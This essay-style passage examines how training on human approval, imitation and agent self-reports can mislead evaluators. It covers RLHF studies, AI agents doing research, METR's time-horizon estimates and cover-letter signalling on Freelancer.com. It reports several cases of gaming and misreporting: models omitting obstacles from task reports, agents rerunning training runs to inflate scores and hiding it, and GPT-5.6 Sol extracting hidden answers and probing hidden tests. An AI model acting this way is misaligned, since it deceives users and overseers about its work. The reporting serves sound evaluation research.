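Developers use people's judgements to train chatbots as well as to rank them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators judge a sample of answers, and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes correct answers more common if the evaluators can recognise them, but it also reinforces anything else they like, even if it is no more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. For example, if a patient trusts confident doctors, a chatbot trained on her verdicts would become more confident, although her trust does not have that effect on her own doctor.

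Suppose a share c of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators accept a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

A = ct + (1 − c)f

If half the answers are correct, and evaluators accept 90% of those and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 65%. Training could raise it to 75% in either of two ways:

| | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Accepted answers that are correct |
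|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| The model is right more often | 70% | 40% | 75% | 84% |
| Its wrong answers convince more people | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

In the last row, the likelihood ratio of an approval has fallen from 2.25 (90/40) to 1.5 (90/60), but a developer who saw only the approval rate would think the two trained models equally good. At the starting point, raising the share of correct answers by one percentage point adds half a point to approval, and so does raising the share of wrong answers that are accepted by one point. Training will therefore tend towards whichever is easier for the model to learn.

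### Copying the style of a stronger model

A model can also learn the features people approve of by imitating a model that already has them. In early 2023, several groups trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators, mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

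About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

They then gave the models tests with known answers. One consisted of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, such as who sang a particular song. These are the scores for two sizes of LLaMA, the model that the researchers started from:

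| Extra training | Smaller LLaMA | Larger LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad imitators, which had impressed the crowd workers, did worse than the models they started from. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on a programming test also didn't improve, even when the researchers added more conversations to the training data. Starting from a larger model helped.

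Some of the fall in the table may come from the scoring, which required an answer to match the expected one exactly. A model trained to chat may give the right name inside a sentence and get no credit, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests. Training on the short factual questions would have taught the model the right format along with some facts. But format is less likely to explain the lack of improvement on multiple-choice questions.

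The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT had answered a prompt with a list, it used one again 83% of the time in a second answer. The original LLaMA used a list for 13% of these prompts, and the most heavily trained imitator for 81%. The likelihood ratio of a list as evidence that an answer came from ChatGPT rather than the weaker model therefore fell from about 6.4 to almost 1. GPT-4 found an authoritative tone in 98% of ChatGPT's answers, and the imitator's share rose from 57% to 98%.

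A few habits of style recur in almost every answer, so a model can learn them from a modest number of examples. Facts differ from one question to the next, and the conversations could teach few of them because they contained perhaps a thousandth as much text as the original training. The crowd workers mostly lacked the knowledge or the time to check facts, so their ratings largely reflected the style the imitators had copied. The ratings were partly right, because the imitators kept to the task while the original LLaMA often ignored instructions. The mistake was to infer from the ratings that the imitators knew as much as ChatGPT.

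### Evaluators before and after feedback training

Unlike the imitators, the models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) were trained on human approval. The study measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after that training.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had experience of such work, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage, but had only three minutes. An average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could do little more than search for the relevant part. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,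 and could run it on their own examples.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest of its tests. This was a realistic stand-in for human judgement because its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

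Training barely changed the share of correct answers in any of the three versions. The evaluators' judgements changed a great deal:

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

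The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. In programming, the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4 points, almost as much as approval. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all the additional approval must have gone to wrong programs. With the specific reward in the reading task, the evaluators misjudged more than half the answers after training. Their errors rose much more than approval, so they also rejected more right answers than before.

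The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and averaged slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Most of them did worse with the trained models, including nine of the ten programmers, although with so few programmers, their result is barely statistically significant.

Because of the time limits, the experiment tested only evaluators in a hurry. In the reading task, the "correct" answer was the one chosen by several people who had no time limit, so careful readers could find it. Visitors to an arena also judge quickly, but a specialist whom a developer pays to spend an afternoon on one answer does not. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or time. Both models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each, and a more capable model has a better chance of winning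 approval by being right.

### Stories cut short in training

That last possibility became the centre of a dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to build on the reading experiment. They reran the training with the Arena reward, and again the reward rose while accuracy fell. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

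They found the reason in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o estimated that the remaining text was not enough to answer between 86% and 88% of the questions. The reward model did not see the story at all. So the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. In the formula, c was stuck near 50%, so almost the only way to raise approval was to make wrong answers more acceptable.

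Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. The missing text explains most of the difference in what the model learned, but the original decline also depended on the older model or how the researchers had prompted it.

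This criticism is serious because Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction. Their reply appears in a version of the critique on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories also shorten long texts in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long document. Some evaluators do work that way, but those in their study could at least search the story. Neither point shows that it is standard practice to train a model on questions it cannot answer.

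The criticism does not refute the whole result. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions and did not show its answers to people, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, had become more convincing. If they had, by as much as in the original experiment, evaluators would accept a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases (28% × 70.2%), down from 24% before training (51% × 46.7%). They would be misled less often overall but would catch a smaller share of the errors.

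The programming result also holds up better than the reading result. The software had cut off the end of about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The safest conclusion from the two papers is that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing when the model has little chance of being right and the evaluator cannot tell whether it is. This is narrower than the original claim, but it may still apply to much future work, since developers want models to attempt tasks at the limit of their ability, where few people can check the answers.

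### Rewarding answers for being right

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, and on the 160 questions they showed to evaluators, acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than under the original rewards. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, so a developer who chose between models by approval might have rejected one that had become more accurate.

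In the reading task, the evaluators often said they were unsure about this model's answers. Its arguments were generally unconvincing because training had rewarded it for choosing the right answer but not for explaining it. People deciding whether to rely on an answer also need the explanation, which is harder to score than a choice between A and B.

An automatic check helps only as far as it covers the task. The original programming reward was an automatic, objective check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Training on it still led evaluators to accept more wrong programs, because a wrong program can pass two easy tests. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key to check against.

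Developers could also reward calibration. The model would give a confidence level with each answer, and training would penalise it by its Brier score, which is higher when the model is confident and wrong. Calibration does not make the model right more often, and a model that gave 50% for every two-way choice could be perfectly calibrated and useless. But readers could at least use the confidence levels to decide which answers to check. This reward, too, requires questions whose answers the trainer knows.

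Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators in a way that rewarded overstating confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator claimed to be certain and $4 if she claimed 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 or $2 respectively. "Unsure" always earned $2. Someone who was 60% sure would make $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting doubt. Even someone who was guessing did best by claiming to be certain. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as real probabilities. The same scheme applied before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why the evaluators got worse.

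Attempts to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity have had mixed results. Earlier researchers built such a detector for a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly. A similar detector did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

### Reports that leave out the obstacle

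In 2026 people increasingly give AI systems whole tasks, such as fixing a program or preparing a spreadsheet, and read only the report at the end. The signal they judge by is then the system's own account of its work.

OpenAI disclosed a problem with such reports when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), argues that models are also getting better at noticing tests, so similar scores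 may hide a decline.

The size of the change is harder to establish. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a news headline that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline does not say compared with what. Even a reliable doubling would mean little without the starting rate. The following made-up figures assume that a finished task always produces a clean report, meaning one that mentions no obstacle, and that an obstacle always leaves the task unfinished:

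| Tasks blocked, out of 100 | Obstacles the model omits | Clean reports | Clean reports on unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| 20 | 20% | 84 | 4 (4.8%) |
| 50 | 20% | 60 | 10 (17%) |

Under these assumptions, the likelihood ratio of a clean report is 1 divided by the omission rate. It falls from 10 to 5 when the omission rate doubles, regardless of how many tasks are blocked. A ratio of 5 is still useful for routine work. In the last row, the same model is given harder tasks, half of which run into an obstacle. The omission rate is unchanged, but one clean report in six now describes unfinished work. A report that mentions a missing file remains good evidence that the file is missing, so the user learns much more from an admitted problem than from a clean report.

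Training on approval could cause such omissions. A grader who reads only the report will not know what it leaves out, and will tend to prefer one that mentions no problems. But OpenAI's result is a rate and does not establish the cause. The omissions could also come from shorter reports, which have less room for things that went wrong. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI describes Astra as more concise by default than its earlier models. Comparing omissions in reports of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

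OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before this one. It dropped those plans in September, partly because Astra did not always accurately disclose what it had or had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Mint also describes a conflict between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authorised limits.

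For GPT-6.2, OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models must often have had the information they left out, since the instructions could not have supplied details such as which file was missing. The instructions are part of Codex, so other companies that build products on the models have to write their own. OpenAI's guide for these companies suggests prompting the model to state its assumptions and to stop and ask when something blocks its work.

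Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what the company had expected. Models that did better in the tests did tend to do better in real use, so the tests are still useful for comparing models, but a user can't work out from them how many clean reports to doubt.

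She can look at the work instead. Owen advises programmers to run the tests themselves and read the changes before accepting them. This takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but checking a sample of clean reports would be enough to estimate how often they are wrong. Checking works best when the result is a program that runs or a file that exists, and less well for a research finding that nobody yet knows how to confirm.

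## Research by AI agents, judged by people who already knew the answer

An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and search the web while it works through a long task, can now take on a whole research project and produce working code, tables of results and an academic paper. Bad research often looks the same, because code can run perfectly while the experiment tests the wrong thing. Few readers rerun the code or know the subject well enough to notice. To address this, two groups of researchers in 2026 gave agents problems that people had already solved, withheld the solutions, and used them to judge the agents' work.

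### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good unpublished paper, then ask the people who wrote the paper to review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

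Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues distrust this test because conference reviewing is erratic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, the second rejects 12 or 13 of the papers the first accepted, or about half. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. If each worthless paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

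The first question in the shadow evaluation came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and concerned the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could control these traits separately and in combination. It also had to test whether the changes affected some behaviour it had not trained for.

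The second question came from the University of Toronto and concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when the difference reduces accuracy but not when it is harmless. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data, and its method had to use something specific to this kind of model.

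Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for renting processors, and full access to the web. The original authors had helped to set these budgets. They scored the finished papers as they would a submission to NeurIPS:

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
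| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

### Good engineering and weak research

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented machines that kept crashing. The one fault they could not repair was a bug in the software that was running them. When Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered this question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

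The agents did worse once they had to decide what their first results meant. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It picked five traits by hand and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. A model trained on formal text will use more words from the formal list even if little else about it has changed. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, therefore called the measure potentially circular, which is an objection to its construct validity. The agent had also planned to claim that its method was better than a rival way of steering models, but found that this was wrong when it gave both methods the same training budget. Running that comparison was good scientific practice, but it left the paper without a main result.

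The agent working on tables rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, after testing them on data it had altered. It then argued that looking inside the model could not produce a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, agreed that the signals it had tried do not work, having found the same in his own research. But he called the argument "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals does not show that every signal would fail.

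The agent also proposed a general-purpose alarm, which Nguyen thought repeated earlier methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of their instructions, acknowledging the rules about exploration time early on and later ignoring them. One never used the paid review that Kirgis and colleagues had bought for it.

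The AI reviewer was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen made later. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

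Kirgis and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding that the model judges research better than it conducts it, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts. To calculate the likelihood ratio of a rejection, they would need to know how often the AI reviewer rejects good papers, and this experiment included no good papers.

To see whether other software and another model would do better, the researchers repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found and used a real dataset in which the data changed over time or between places, which was a clear improvement. However, it also produced no new method, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for a large experiment or for writing. Counting two earlier pilots, the study consists of five runs on two questions, so it is better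 evidence of how agents can fail than of how often they do.

### Reviewers with a solution of their own

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had his own answer to the question. Either fact could have made them harsher. Africa's notes contain one sign of this. He wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was to map traits in a way that would help researchers design new personas. He said he would leave this comment out of a real review, and a reviewer with no paper of his own on the subject could not have made it.

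Their main objections do not depend on their own solutions, though. The AI reviewer, which had not seen the human papers, also criticised the hand-picked traits and the general conclusion drawn from six failed statistics. Nguyen's knowledge of the answer helped the agent in one respect, since Nguyen could confirm that its negative results were right, where another reviewer might have suspected a programming error.

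The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and Stephan Rabanser belongs both to its core team and to the group that wrote the original paper on tables. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent. The team published both reviews in full so that readers could check its interpretation, but it withheld the agent's version of the paper on tables and the detailed record of that run because the original was still unpublished.

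A better-controlled experiment would give human researchers the same question, budget and six days, then mix their papers with the agents' and hide who wrote which. The original authors had worked for months and used far more processor time for training than the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This answers the complaint that the agents had too few resources, but it does not show what a specialist would have achieved in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper, whereas a person with no results by then could have said so and kept working.

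### A hidden method as a yardstick

Epoch AI, a research group, chose a problem with a numerical score so that its test would depend less on a reviewer's opinion. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it asked agents to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. Human researchers had recently published one such technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

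SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline method served as the unit of measurement:

Share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 40 and SDPO scores 60, an agent whose method scores 47 has achieved 35% of the human gain. The hidden method also shows that a large improvement was possible. If an agent finds nothing, the reason can't be that there was nothing to find, whereas on an open question nobody could rule that out.

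On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol had also raised its score in ways unrelated to the method. After Owen and Bye adjusted for both, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 43 in the example. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that one might score well by luck, just as the best of many chatbot variants can in an arena. According to the transcripts, both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only briefly in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

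The reports also described the new techniques in detail but barely acknowledged earlier work. Owen and Bye say the reports were not directly untrue but left out that the techniques did little, already existed, or both. A specialist who read only the report might have spent days trying to build on a useless method.

The agents in the shadow evaluation behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Five times, an assistant created by an agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, and in the shadow evaluation it honestly reported a negative finding. Perhaps the agents behaved differently because Epoch AI's task had a score that reruns could raise, whereas a conference paper has no such score. Training on approval may also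 encourage overstated reports, but neither study tested for causes.

SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, and Owen and Bye describe no human team that started from the same baseline with the same 3,000 hours. The 15% figure compares one AI system's attempt with a human success, not with a typical human attempt. Fable 5's result may also understate what the model can do. Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not test it, and Epoch AI may have used the limited version.

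Hiding a method from a model also fails if the method is in its training data. Newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Its report did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the code for that name. An evaluator who had not checked for contamination could have taken this for a discovery. Yet no model matched the original result, even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, so finding the idea was not the only difficulty. The agents in the shadow evaluation could run experiments without help, but that does not seem to be enough to make a delicate training method work as well as its inventors did.

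### A test score that depends on how cheating counts

An automatic test relies on neither a reviewer's opinion nor the agent's own report, but an agent can exploit the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

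METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and the estimate depended mostly on which it chose:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if METR drops those attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the other two.

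METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible rule for a test, because a customer who wants working software has no use for an answer obtained by cheating. But using the rule to estimate ability means assuming that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. If the cheating attempts are counted as successes, the assumption is that it could have solved them all. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

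METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Some of those benchmark results came from OpenAI, which had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI had announced Sol with a record score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, points out that the company says in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. This doesn't show that Sol cheated on that benchmark, but a reader would want to know how the testers had checked for cheating.

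### Rapid progress with people in charge

Inflated reports and cheating do not show that the models are incompetent. On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

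According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and its wider range for the speed-up itself is 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included scores for three unreleased models, so METR did not have to rely on the models' reports about themselves. One main weakness of the evidence is that the scores cover tasks that are easy to measure, which leaves out most of what Africa and Nguyen were judging. The other is that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to trust METR on that point, much as Goldman's novice has to trust a licensing board.

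METR also collected a weaker signal, the employees' own impressions. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right if other steps delay the work, or if the extra output has yet to reach a finished model. But someone who had only the employees' estimates could easily have overestimated the progress.

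The shadow evaluation is compatible with METR's findings because it left the agents to work alone, whereas people at Anthropic remained in control and mainly used AI as a research assistant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) helps show why this difference matters. It estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

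Suppose a project has five such tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success. An agent working alone would get all five right only about 2% of the time. A researcher who checked each result and redid the failures would finish the project while doing only about half of the tasks herself. The agent saves her time as long as she can recognise failures quickly. This is not always easy. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

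Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Specialists can check a mathematical proof without already knowing the answer, and 80,000 Hours notes that AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. An evaluator therefore can't infer an agent's competence in one kind of research from its record in another.

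The two main studies tested models from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models on a larger set of papers. They will need new questions, because the paper on personas is now public and future models may train on it.

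## Job applications and mathematics papers after AI made writing cheap

Africa and Nguyen, who reviewed the agents' papers, knew that an AI had written them. An employer reading a cover letter or a referee reading a stranger's mathematics paper seldom knows whether an AI wrote it. Both could once assume that the sender had spent time on the text and understood the subject well enough to write it, so the text was useful evidence about the sender. Language models have weakened that assumption.

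### Why effort can be evidence of ability

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a costly signal can reveal ability even if it has no other use. Suppose able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers pay each worker what they believe that worker produces. Employers can't see ability, but they can see how much effort, y, went into a cover letter. This effort costs an able worker the equivalent of y/2 in pay and anyone else y, perhaps because the able worker grasps the job sooner and has more to say about it.

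Employers pay 2 to anyone whose letter reaches a required level of effort, y, and 1 to everybody else, so reaching the level adds 1 to a worker's pay. An able worker will make the effort if y/2 is less than 1, so when y is below 2, and the others only if y is less than 1. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, an able worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by writing the letter and 1 by not writing it, while anyone else ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by writing it and 1 by not writing it. Only able workers write the letter, so employers can rely on it to identify them, although writing it has made nobody more productive.

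Now suppose AI cuts both costs to a tenth, and the best possible letter is y = 2. A letter still costs able workers half as much as it costs the others, but employers would have to require a level between 10 and 20 to separate the two groups, and no letter can reach that. The best letter costs able workers 0.1 and the others 0.2, so everyone sends it. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the employer learns nothing from it.

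Employers then have to pay everyone the average. If 30 of 100 workers are able, the average is 1.3, which leaves able workers with 1.2 and the others with 1.1. The able workers are slightly worse off than before, even though their letters now take less effort, and the others are better off. If more than 35% of workers were able, the average would be high enough for both groups to gain, since nobody would need to put much effort into proving themselves. But an employer who needed an able worker for a particular job would still be unable to identify one.

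### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

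Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade about 1.6 million proposals on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each question. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the job and understood its goal. The other four were about general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. Tailoring points counted double, and a proposal lost them all if it was more than 96% identical to another by the same freelancer. They then rescaled the total to a scale of 0 to 18.

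For example, a proposal with 4 tailoring points and 6 general points would score (2 × 4 + 6) × 18/28 = 9. If it were a copy, it would lose the tailoring points and score only 6 × 18/28, or about 3.9. The median score before ChatGPT was also 3.9, so the typical proposal probably contained little tailoring. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

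In those years, the proposals with the highest scores won the job nearly four times as often as the average one. Some of that advantage could have come from the applicants' prices or reputations. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated how much less an otherwise similar applicant would have had to charge for the same chance of winning. They did the same for the site's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past work there. These are the price cuts that matched an increase of one standard deviation in each measure, among applications that the employer had probably seen:

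| | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

According to the paper's abstract, employers would pay for tailoring before language models but not after. The table supports a weaker claim, since the later figure, $14.85, is more than half of the earlier one. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points and the value of each point fell further, by almost two-thirds.

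Employers may have been paying too much even then. Before ChatGPT, each additional point in a winning proposal's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the score did not predict this. Both results cover only freelancers who were hired, and an employer who hired someone despite a generic proposal may have had another good reason to.

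The likely cause of the change is a tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, which writes a proposal at the click of a button. Proposals from this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, freelancers had spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, so the tool did not have to save them much work to have this effect. Even this small effort had been enough to make the signal informative, because most applicants did not think a given job was worth two minutes of their time.

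### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert also wanted to know who loses work when proposals stop being informative. They could not tell from the later data, because language models may also have changed which jobs people post and how well freelancers do them. So they fitted a version of Spence's model to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without the signal from proposals.

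In their model, each applicant has an ability and a minimum price at which the job is worth doing. Neither is in the data, but both can be inferred from applicants' prices and effort, if they choose these well. Suppose a freelancer who asks for $140 has a 4% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Asking for a dollar more would gain her 4 cents on average and cost her 0.05% of her profit. The two balance when the profit is $80, so her minimum price must be $60. If another minute of writing would raise her chance of winning by half a percentage point, it would be worth 40 cents to her. Since she stops there, she must value avoiding that minute's work at about 40 cents. Someone who keeps writing for longer when the gain is the same must find the effort easier, and in the model that means higher ability.

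The simulated employers see an applicant's price, reputation and country and how quickly she applied, but no proposal. Compared with the simulated market in which proposals still signal ability, they hire the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, and the share of jobs filled barely changes. The information employers still have accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able freelancers also tend to have slightly higher minimum prices, so they can't make up for the lack of proposals by charging less than others.

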